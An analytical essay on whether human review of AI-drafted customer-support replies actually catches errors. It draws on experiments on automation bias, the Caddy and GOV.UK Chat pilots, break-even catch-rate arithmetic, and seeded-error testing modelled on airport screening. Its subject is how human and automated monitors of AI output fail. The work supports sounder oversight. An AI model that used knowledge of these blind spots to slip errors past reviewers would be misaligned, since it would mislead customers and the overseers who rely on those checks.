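The worker also needs protection when he doubts a draft that turns out to be right, because this will happen often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, the advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice (9.7% of all trials), but also about 28% of the right advice (20.8% of all trials). They chose correctly in about 64% of trials and would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice.

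A support desk can avoid some of that loss by letting workers stop a draft on a hunch but expecting them to open the source before they write a different reply. Managers should review accepted drafts as well as rejected ones, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for human oversight generally. If managers question only rejections, a worker who wants to avoid questions will send the draft.

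### Training on the policy and on the tool

A worker can't look up every sentence, so he has to know the policy well enough to tell which ones to check. For the dishwasher guarantee, he should know that it changed last spring, covers only registered machines and has different terms in Ireland. The most useful training may be a five-minute lesson in the week a rule changes, when the old article is most likely to still be in use.

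A support worker also needs to know where this particular tool fails. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI systems that can be wrong. General warnings that the software makes mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, and in one study they improved people's checking in three kinds of task. A worker who is told "The assistant can't see repair plans sold in shops" knows what to ask the customer, which he couldn't learn from "AI can make mistakes" because that applies equally to every draft.

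Practice on wrong drafts can teach a support worker what errors look like. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose exercises that test whether staff recognise mistakes in AI advice, though they haven't run a trial. For a support desk, the practice set should include drafts that rely on an outdated article, leave out a condition or invent a rule, mixed with plenty of correct drafts.

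Workers also have to learn how their own decisions turned out. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds, but the researchers told them the right answers. The paper warns that such feedback may be rare in practice. On a support desk, the customer who was wrongly told yes about the opened item will probably complain to a different worker. Unless the firm sends the case back to the worker who approved the reply, that worker will go on thinking the draft was fine.

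### Time, and evidence other than the draft

A time target has to include opening the source. Firms may find this hard to accept because it can use up the time that the drafts save. In the Alibaba trial, access to drafts shortened the average chat by about six seconds. Workers used a draft in 21.5% of chats, so the assumed 40-second check on each one would take

40 × 0.215 = 8.6 seconds per chat.

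The length of a chat isn't quite the same as a worker's own time, but a firm that lowers its target by six seconds when it introduces the software has already taken away the time workers need for checking. It would do better to time some workers as they open the order and the policy, and base the target on those times.

Support workers need more time to check longer texts. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, had its advisers review more than 500 machine-drafted letters confirming the advice that clients had received. According to the trust's *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, over 45% were ready to send unchanged and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. An adviser who took the client's call can compare the letter with what she remembers, but a support worker who joins a chat after the chatbot has no memory of the earlier conversation.

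A support worker needs evidence independent of the draft, such as the customer's message, the order and the full article. If the article itself is out of date, a dated list of recent policy changes beside the draft or a colleague who knows the current rule would expose the mistake.

### The opened item under two kinds of check

Suppose a worker gets the draft that wrongly lets a customer return an opened item. Under a nominal check, he sees it with a one-line summary that leaves out the word "opened", and the returns policy is in another system. He can send the draft with one click but has to fill out a form to reject it, and two other customers are waiting. He reads the draft, finds it clear and polite, and sends it after eight seconds, which the log records as a human approval.

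Under a real check, the same worker sees the customer's message next to the draft, with the returns clause beneath it. He knows from practice that this assistant tends to drop conditions from the returns policy, so he checks the clause and finds that the item must be unopened. He discards the draft with a click, explains the rule and asks whether anything is wrong with the item, because faulty goods come under different rules. If the customer says the shop's website promised otherwise, he can offer a credit within his limit or ask the returns team to decide. He also reports the draft so that the team can find out why the assistant omitted the condition before another customer asks.

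The real check takes perhaps a minute longer, and the customer may like the answer less. The firm made it possible by changing what was on the worker's screen, what he had practised and what he could do about an error, without needing him to be more conscientious.

### Making people answer first

Several remedies that sound as sensible as these changes have failed in experiments. One is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer, for example by having them write their own first.

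In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on work very close to customer support. Thirty-four employees of IBM, where the researchers work, each answered eight questions about staff benefits and travel rules. For each question, they had a policy document, averaging 555 words, and a machine-written draft. Four of the eight drafts contained made-up answers. On half the tasks, each participant had one of three aids: writing an answer before seeing the draft, reading the document first, or seeing highlights on the passages most similar to the draft.

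Wrong drafts lowered the quality of the final answers from 5.77 to 4.34 on a score built from six yes-or-no questions. None of the aids significantly reduced this drop. With only about 11 people per aid, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Some participants made correct answers worse after seeing the draft. One had written that they didn't have the information, but after reading the draft told the customer to sign up for a new employer's benefits. Another kept the draft's statement that staff could use the company credit card for a private hotel stay and added the actual rule, that staff must use their own card, so the customer would have received both statements.

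Even so, participants used the draft in only 13.3% of tasks when it was wrong, compared with 91.6% when it was right. This is much better than the physicians' misses or the Taobao logs would suggest. The participants had the policy open, instructions to check the draft against it and no customers waiting, which are most of the conditions for a real check. But everyone had the policy, so the study can't show how much it helped. The drafts also came from Flan-T5, an old model whose errors may have been easier to spot.

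Writing an answer first takes time, and participants resented it. One said, "It's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch". The requirement may also lead people to use the draft more when they don't have to write first. On tasks without their assigned aid, people in the write-first group used the draft 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that the write-first group was making up for the extra effort, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09).

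Results elsewhere are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on one-off decisions, in which forcing methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before their final review, one group identified the assumptions behind the AI's plan, another answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered "what if" questions, though participants thought the "what if" questions were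 more helpful. The group that looked for assumptions didn't differ significantly from the control group.

In a further analysis in the same study, adjusted for differences between people, looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of an accurate review compared with the control group. That contradicts the raw results, in which the people who looked for assumptions were the most accurate. The adjusted figures also reverse the raw finding that people did worse on faulty drafts, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. A firm shouldn't choose a forcing method on this evidence.

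### Showing sources and flagging doubt

There is better evidence for showing workers source passages than for showing them explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), showing sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more appropriately on right ones. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

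In five studies with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. Checking a draft reply against a linked ten-page returns policy may be no easier than writing the reply unaided. Checking it against the relevant clause, printed under the draft, should be easier, but the software has to choose the right clause. A participant in the IBM study complained that the highlighting nearly always missed the part of the document that contained the answer.

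Software can also flag the uncertain parts of its answers. The review by Blanchard and colleagues includes experiments in which such highlighting changed people's behaviour. In another experiment, explanations that matched the model's internal confidence brought people's confidence in the model closer to its accuracy. Flags would help with a doubtful repair charge, but not with an error that the model copies with high confidence from an outdated article. The lack of a flag would give workers some reason to trust the wrong sentence.

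Nearly all the studies in the review measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether people had become suspicious or checked anything. So a firm that adopts one of these remedies can't assume that it works by making workers open the source.

### Practice with failures and accountability for results

Practising on a machine's mistakes can backfire. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Some first practised on eight reviews, half of them with wrong advice, and learned after each one whether the advice was right. This group didn't become better at telling when to follow the AI but relied on it less, perhaps because they had seen its weaknesses early.

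Teaching people about a language model's specific weaknesses has also had mixed results. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), people who learned a model's patterns of failure became better at predicting its errors in 10 subjects and worse in four. Training for a support desk therefore needs to be tested on each topic. A lesson about missing guarantee conditions could help workers check drafts about guarantees but also lead them to reject good drafts about delivery.

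The evidence for holding workers accountable for results is indirect, since the warranty experiment by Le and Kunz didn't show that accountability made people trust the wrong letter less overall. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, and the studies that found bias with this setup found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants in the remaining studies had no incentive to review the advice properly.

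That would favour giving workers a stake in the right answer, but experts also differ from online volunteers in what they know. The physicians who missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts were also experts doing familiar work. If a firm judges workers on outcomes, it should look at whether the answer was correct and hold them responsible only for errors they had the means to find and correct.

### Caddy and its separate approver

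A firm can also give the check to someone else. Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, does this with Caddy, a drafting assistant it developed with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the pilot's process. An adviser helping a client types a question into Caddy, which searches GOV.UK, the government's website, and Citizens Advice's own knowledge base, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor, who can edit the draft, approves or rejects it with a thumbs up or down. The adviser then explains the approved answer to the client.

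i.AI's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, specifies that the supervisor reviews the response before the adviser can see it. A busy adviser therefore can't send the draft first and ask afterwards. The supervisor has more experience and permission to refuse. But she hasn't spoken to the client and depends on the adviser's question. If the adviser leaves out a fact like "opened", the supervisor may approve an answer that is correct for a different case. The adviser has to compare the approved answer with what the client said, so the service needs two checks by people who know different things.

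i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised trial. According to its own summary, *Caddy*, 80% of the responses were good enough to pass on without revision, and advisers got a validated response in about four minutes. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from more than 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. The Stanford account puts the time for a response at ten minutes before Caddy.

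None of the published accounts measures the supervisor's effect on errors. The trial compared advisers with and without Caddy, and no group received Caddy's drafts unapproved. Supervisors evidently didn't approve drafts automatically, since about a fifth weren't approved as written, but the accounts don't separate wrong answers from vague or incomplete ones.

The Stanford account treats the 80% of answers that supervisors approved as correct, but reports no independent check of them. This assumes that supervisors miss no errors. If 40 of every 800 approved answers had been wrong, the approval rate would still have been 80%. Advisers' confidence can't show that the answers were correct either, because people in the rigged-chatbot experiments also became more confident while accepting wrong answers.

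*i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) proposes a similar set-up for testing i.AI's tools, in which an operator uses the tool and a supervisor checks the output. This can show how good the supervisor thinks the drafts are, but measuring how well the supervisor checks them would require knowing which drafts were wrong.

At Citizens Advice, too, advisers had to wait for a separate approver. Some in the pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the charity was considering this for experienced staff. In March 2025, *Building Caddy*, published by the Scottish voluntary-sector body SCVO, still described supervisors as reviewing every draft. By September 2026, more than 40 offices used Caddy, and i.AI's page *Building better frontline services* described it as sending responses for human checks "when needed". The page doesn't explain who decides when a check is needed. Saving supervisors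 for harder questions may well be sensible, but the trial doesn't show that it is safe, because supervisors checked every answer in the version tested.

### Which replies are worth a full review

A full review is worth most when a mistake would do serious harm and nobody could undo it in time. The expected loss from a wrong reply is roughly

L = qR + (1 − q)H,

where H is the harm if nobody notices, q is the chance that someone notices in time to put it right, and R is the cost of doing so. Assume again that 2% of drafts are wrong, a check finds seven errors in ten and a worker's time costs 25p a minute. Looking at the policy for 40 seconds then pays for itself if L is above about £12. A four-minute review, about as long as Caddy takes to return an approved answer, pays if L is above about £71.

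The figures in the table are invented, apart from the amounts already used for these customers.

| Wrong reply | H | q | R | L | Check worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing time is an hour out | £5 | 0 | – | £5 | None on each reply |
| Shop will accept the opened item | £40 | 0 | – | £40 | 40 seconds |
| Customer must pay for the dishwasher repair | £120 | 0.5 | £10 | £65 | 40 seconds |
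| Bank won't refund the disputed payment | £2,000 | 0.5 | £50 | £1,025 | Full review |

Which category a reply falls into depends on the error rate. If the assistant is wrong about guarantees 10% of the time, the threshold for a full review falls to about £14, and the dishwasher reply should get one. A firm therefore needs to know the assistant's error rate for each topic.

H should also include losses that the customer never discovers or complains about. Some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value. For example, if a customer asks whether she can keep running a dishwasher that is leaking near a socket, a wrong yes could lead to her being injured, so the firm should use a fixed safety instruction or have a qualified person answer.

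Errors that each cost little can add up when they come from the same article. If 500 customers are given the wrong closing time, they lose £2,500 between them. One person can prevent this by checking the article, which takes far less work than checking 500 replies.

Some questions need a person even when a wrong answer would do little harm. The consultancy dxw tested an assistant for staff at England's Department for Education. It saved no time on simple questions that staff could answer from memory, and it was less useful when its documents covered many parts of a complex subject. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) advises asking whether the documentation answers the incoming questions, because the software can't handle those that need judgement, context or a discussion with another team. A request for an exception to the guarantee should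 therefore go to a person from the start, even if only £20 is at stake.

### The case for a person on every reply

Sorting works only if someone can tell which cases are risky, and the customer's first message may not show it. The dishwasher customer with an unrecorded repair plan looks like any other customer whose guarantee has run out. A worker who reads every case can ask an unexpected question, notice that someone is confused or frightened, and take responsibility for the answer. New workers also benefit from good drafts, and they learn the job on the easy cases that sorting would take away. There is some reason to hope, from the IBM study, that people reject most wrong drafts when they have the policy in front of them and time to read it.

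Workers' attention is limited, so if a firm has them review every reply, each one may get only eight seconds. The best evidence for reviewing every reply would come from a trial that randomly sends some drafts to workers who meet the conditions for a real check and others straight to customers, with independent experts judging the answers. Universal review would be worthwhile if it stopped enough harmful errors, especially in cases that a sorting rule would have classified as safe.

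### The case for an openly labelled machine answer

If a worker would only relay a machine's answer, the customer gains little from having his name on it. Sending the answer directly, labelled as the machine's, gets her the same text sooner and doesn't suggest that anyone has checked it. It also leaves the worker free for customers who need a person.

Suppose a team has 50 hours a day for 1,000 questions, or three minutes each. If a chatbot answers 600 routine ones and 100 of those customers then ask for a person, the team has 500 questions left and six minutes for each. The 100 customers who asked for a person can get an independent second opinion, provided the worker looks at the case before seeing the chatbot's answer.

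GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British government services, is an example of this. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked over 26,000 questions. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average and linked to the official guidance. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. The assessors used a strict standard, and many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of a question. In a follow-up survey that seems to have had only 45 responses, 73% of app users found the service useful and 64% were satisfied.

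The pilots also had problems that a label can't fix. One answer in ten fell short, and the software gave no answer to 12% of the questions within its scope. Some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, but GOV.UK Chat couldn't yet transfer them to one. A customer who doesn't suspect an error won't ask for a person, even if the button for reaching one works. Since general warnings do little, the link to the source and the route to a person matter more than the label. Customers also rated Alibaba's supervised chatbot much lower than human workers, even in routine chats.

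A trial would favour labelled answers only if customers given a machine answer, a source and a quick route to a person acted on no more wrong answers than customers given a worker's reply. The trial should report results separately for people who find the service hard to use, since they may be the least likely to open the source or ask for help.

### The case for automated checks with people for exceptions

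Software can compare every draft with its source, at any hour and without getting bored. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for evaluating answers, including groundedness, which means that a response strictly follows the guidance the software retrieved. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, has explored automated review for a similar reason. Its *Research note annexes* states that "humans can only read so much text in a short space of time".

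An automated check could also improve the human one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. If the software flags 16 of the wrong drafts and 5% of the correct ones, workers get 65 drafts to review, about a quarter of them wrong. That error rate gives workers a good reason to look closely, and they could spend several minutes on each draft. The four errors the software misses would go out with no human check.

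The errors that get through may be the ones that matter most. A draft can pass a groundedness check even if it copies an outdated article or misses a repair plan in another system. i.AI found a similar weakness in Medguard, an experimental system that looked for problems with patients' medicines. *Building better frontline services* reports that, in 277 cases reviewed by experts, the system detected every known prescribing issue and raised false alarms for 17% of patients, but both identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases. It struggled mainly with reasoning about the patient's circumstances, not with medical knowledge.

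Automated checking would be worth using if tests showed that it caught errors workers miss, including those caused by outdated articles and incomplete records as well as invented facts. The tests would also need to show that the checker makes different mistakes from the drafting assistant, because two models that use the same outdated guarantee will both give £120 as the amount the customer owes.

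## How to measure whether the check catches errors

To decide whether to keep a person on every reply, label the machine's answers or rely on automated checks, a firm needs to know how many wrong drafts its workers stop. The figures that support software usually collects don't show this.

### Figures that look like checking

The share of drafts that workers edit is ambiguous, because a worker can soften the greeting and leave the one-year guarantee in, or check a good draft and send it unchanged. A draft may stay open for two minutes because the worker is reading the policy or because they are answering someone in another chat. Fast, pleasant replies get higher ratings, and at Alibaba ratings rose while repeat contacts stayed the same.

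Handle time is a misleading measure of whether the check works, because it improves when workers stop checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use the same model to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft without checking it and finishes in six. Judged by time alone, the second analyst looks far more productive, although both errors are still in the brief.

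Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer, which checked briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo told it that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It worked faster but let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Because the reviewer was an AI, this result isn't direct evidence about human reviewers.

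The rejection rate is more useful if the firm knows how often the drafts are wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI in software development, recommends comparing the two, since someone who never overrides a machine that makes errors isn't reviewing it. The comparison can expose a worker who approves every draft, but it can't show whether a worker rejects the right ones. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and he rejects 50, he may have caught all the errors or none.

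### Wrong replies with and without review

Three numbers determine whether review helps: e, the share of drafts that are wrong; c, the catch rate; and f, the share of correct drafts that the reviewer spoils. The share of replies that go out wrong is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Take 1,000 drafts with e = 5%, c = 30% and f = 1%.

| | Right reply sent | Wrong reply sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 15 | 35 | 50 |
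| Correct drafts | about 940 | about 10 | 950 |

About 45 customers get a wrong answer, compared with 50 without review. A worker who replaces a wrong draft with a different wrong answer hasn't caught the error. A worker who rejects a correct draft and writes another correct reply has wasted time but hasn't introduced an error.

Review reduces the number of wrong replies only if the formula gives less than e, which means

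c > f(1 − e)/e.

Here the break-even catch rate is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19%. If all wrong replies are equally serious, a reviewer who catches less than 19% of errors does more harm than good.

The share of errors a reviewer must catch to break even rises steeply as the software improves. If only 1% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer still spoils 1% of the correct ones, he has to catch 99% of the errors. He may spoil fewer, because people who trust the drafts change them less, but he will probably also catch a smaller share of errors once they are rare. In the experiment where people rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, a quarter of the advice was wrong, so they would have had to reject over 80% of the wrong advice to break even.

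The same numbers show how much review time it takes to prevent one error. Glancing at each of 1,000 drafts for eight seconds takes 133 minutes and, with the figures in the table, prevents 5.5 wrong replies, at about 24 minutes each. A 40-second check that catches 70% of errors takes 667 minutes and prevents 25.5 wrong replies, at about 26 minutes each. A firm that shortens its reviews to save money may therefore spend almost as much per prevented error while preventing far fewer errors. The cost of review per prevented error is a version of what Lijo calls the break-even defect cost, because review pays for itself only if an average wrong reply costs more than that to put right.

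### Planting wrong drafts

The most direct way to estimate c is a seeded test, in which the firm plants drafts it knows are wrong and counts how many its workers stop.

1. An expert takes a past enquiry, works out the right answer from the current policy and records the clause that settles it.
2. The tester makes one change to a correct draft, such as removing the condition that the dishwasher must be registered.
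3. The software puts the altered draft in a worker's ordinary queue, with the same sources and the same one-click send button as any other draft.
4. If the worker presses send, the software holds the reply back and tells him soon afterwards that it was a test.
5. The tester records whether he corrected the error, passed the case to a colleague, edited the draft but left the error in, or sent it unchanged.

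*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), written for science teaching, likewise recommends starting with an independently established answer, a verified reference and one known change. Because there is only one change, the tester knows which error the worker noticed.

The fourth step matters most, since a firm that sends customers false answers to test its staff causes the harm it wanted to measure. Having a colleague play the customer is safer, because nobody loses money if the block fails. Each test still occupies the worker for a few minutes while real customers wait, which is a reason to limit the number of tests.

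The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real errors. Suppose workers catch 80% of visible errors, such as the wrong product name, and 10% of errors that they can find only by opening a source. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 45%. If only one real error in ten is visible, the catch rate for real errors is 17%, which is below the break-even point in the example. The firm can avoid this mistake by auditing drafts first and planting errors in the proportions it finds.

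Repeating the test in a quiet room, with the policy open and nobody waiting, helps to explain the result. If workers catch 30% of the seeded errors in the live queue but 80% in the quiet room, they know the rules well enough, and training is unlikely to help much. If they catch 30% in both settings, more time alone won't help.

### How many seeds are enough

A team that catches 15 of 50 planted errors has a catch rate of 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 44%. The lower end is almost exactly the break-even point, so the test barely shows that the review does any good. If the team catches 60 of 200, the interval narrows to between 24% and 37%. Both calculations treat each planted error as an independent trial. The real uncertainty is greater if the firm shows the same few planted errors to many workers, or many planted errors to a few workers.

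The firm also needs a precise estimate of f, the share of correct drafts that workers spoil. If they spoil five of 500, the estimate is 1%, but the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4% to 2.3%. Across that interval, the break-even catch rate rises from 8% to 44%. Correct drafts are plentiful, so the firm can narrow the interval by checking more of them.

Planting too many errors distorts the result, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. If 1% of drafts are wrong and the firm adds 50 wrong ones to every 1,000, workers meet errors nearly six times as often as usual. A firm that runs such a test for a week and then stops will overestimate the share of errors its workers catch during the rest of the year. If it plants errors permanently, the extra vigilance is real and may be worth having.

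### What airports have learned

Airports have used a permanent version for many years. Threat image projection inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was a test.

Screeners who score higher on projected images also tend to do better in covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score, the odds of passing a covert test rose by almost half. But screeners found only 79% of the items in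 covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the projected images. A catch rate measured with seeded errors in customer support is likely to be too high as well, because real errors can be harder to spot than the ones a tester thinks of.

Seeds can also be easier to spot because they look unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 projected images. Screeners more easily detected items that lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag. About one in six images had this flaw, and the researchers estimated that removing it would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The effect could be larger for planted drafts if a manager writes them in a style the assistant never uses. The drafts should be more realistic if the assistant is given an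 outdated article and writes the error itself.

Planted errors that are easy to spot don't separate good checkers from poor ones. In Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, cabin-baggage screeners found nearly all the projected items, and their scores in one period were a poor predictor of their scores in another (correlation at most 0.58). With harder images for checked baggage, the correlation between scores on odd and even days exceeded 0.9 after six months. The harder images also had fixed backgrounds, which may explain part of the increase.

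Hofer and Schwaninger found another problem that applies to f. Some cabin screeners almost never raised an alarm on a bag without a projected item, while one did so for 19% of such bags. A screener who raised an alarm on every bag would catch every bomb, so the checked-baggage system also included harmless test bags. A support desk should likewise include drafts that it has verified as correct in its tests.

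The people who run the test can spoil it too. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, describes covert tests by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports. Local TSA staff ran the tests until the agency hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. One likely reason is that screeners had recognised the testers or known a test was coming. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019) reports that another TSA office had sent some testers to the same airports repeatedly. That office later began choosing airports at random and barred testers from returning too soon. A support manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate shouldn't choose the seeded errors or decide when workers see them.

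According to GAO, the TSA eventually concluded that projected images kept screeners alert but didn't help it design training, because the system inserted the images at random. A support desk can avoid this problem by recording the topic and type of every error it plants.

### Fairness to the workers

A missed seeded error shows that the check failed, but not whose fault it was. The worker may have had three other chats open, or no access to the relevant article. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, cites a study of projected images in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high, which is too soon for their skill to have changed much.

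American screeners who fail a covert test must take remedial training before they return to the task, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their projection scores. A support desk has far less data on each person. If the whole team catches 30% of errors and each worker sees five seeded errors, about 17% of average workers will catch none by chance. Buser and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, required around 100 images per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, which required 214 images on average. If a support worker handles 100 drafts a day and one in 200 contains a seeded error, the worker will need 200 working days to see 100 of them.

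A firm should therefore use seeded tests to judge the arrangement, not the individual worker. It should tell workers that it plants errors, though not when, and show them each error they miss while they still remember the case. For each planted error, it should log how many chats the worker had open, whether he opened the source and whether he had permission to change the answer. Managers can also give the same errors to experienced supervisors under the same time limit. If the supervisors miss them too, disciplining the workers would be unfair and pointless.

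*Builder, Defender, Breaker* says a decision shouldn't be in a review queue if a competent reviewer needs more time than the process allows. For a support desk, that means either giving the worker more time or sending the answer labeled as machine-written.

### Auditing the replies that went out

Planting errors tests only whether the check catches the kinds of errors that someone thought to plant. To find other errors, a firm has to compare a random sample of sent replies with the policy.

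Call centres have long sampled their workers' conversations, but usually too few. Robinson's *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month* reports a 2013 poll of 115 people on a trade website, in which about two-thirds said their centre checked six calls or fewer per worker each month. The poll is old and small, but Call Centre Helper's *What’s the Best Sample Size for Quality Scoring?* still cites a consultant's advice that five or six is often considered optimal. If 4.5% of a worker's replies are wrong, a sample of six will contain no wrong reply about three times out of four. Samples of this size are much more useful for estimating a whole team's error rate, since six replies from each of 100 workers provide 600 replies and about 27 errors.

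The scoring can also measure the wrong thing. Gallup observes that quality monitors often listen for phrases that workers must use in every call, whatever the context. By that standard, the shop's polite but false "yes" about the opened item could get full marks.

A better audit judges the substance of the reply. The auditor should see the conversation, the order and the current policy, confirmed by the team that owns it, because the knowledge base article may be the source of the error. Lijo recommends a blind audit of finished work, which here means that the auditor doesn't know who sent the reply or whether it began as a draft. A separate auditor can then judge the original draft. With both verdicts, the firm can place each case in one of the four cells of the table above and estimate e, c and f from real errors. But wrong drafts are rare, and at a 5% error rate the firm has to audit 1,000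 cases to find 50, so estimating the catch rate with seeds takes less work.

A small audit that finds no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If all 30 replies in an audit are correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 replies with no errors.

Some errors appear only later, as when the dishwasher customer finds her repair plan in a drawer a month after paying £120. For part of the sample, the firm should wait long enough for such errors to appear, then look up any refunds, rejected returns and complaints that followed the answer, and ask the customer whether it was right.

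The firm has to repeat the measurements whenever it changes the model, the articles or the workload. Lijo's mathematical model of checking predicts that a better assistant may save time without reducing the errors that get through, because a sensible worker checks less as the drafts improve. This is only a prediction, but it gives the firm a reason not to assume that an upgrade has made the replies more accurate.

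### Before telling customers that a person checks

*Human review*, part of the UK regulator ICO's audit toolkit for AI decisions, expects firms to document their sampling method, sample size and target accuracy, and to log why reviewers overrode the system. It also lists "mystery shopping" with misleading information as an option. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that firms should test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently, instead of making nominal claims of human oversight.

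For a support desk, those demands come down to a short file of evidence. Before it tells customers that a person checks its answers, a firm should be able to show

- how often the drafts are wrong on each main topic, from an audit against current policy,
- what share of realistic planted errors the workers stop, with the number of seeds and the interval,
- how many correct drafts they spoil, and that the catch rate is clearly above the break-even point,
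- how many sent replies are wrong, including those that only a later outcome revealed,
- that workers had the time, sources and permission to correct an answer under normal workloads, and
- who ran the tests, when, and on which version of the software.

A firm should promise customers a human check only for the kinds of answers it has tested its workers on. If its workers reliably catch errors about refunds but it has never tested them on guarantees, it can tell customers only that a person checks answers about refunds.
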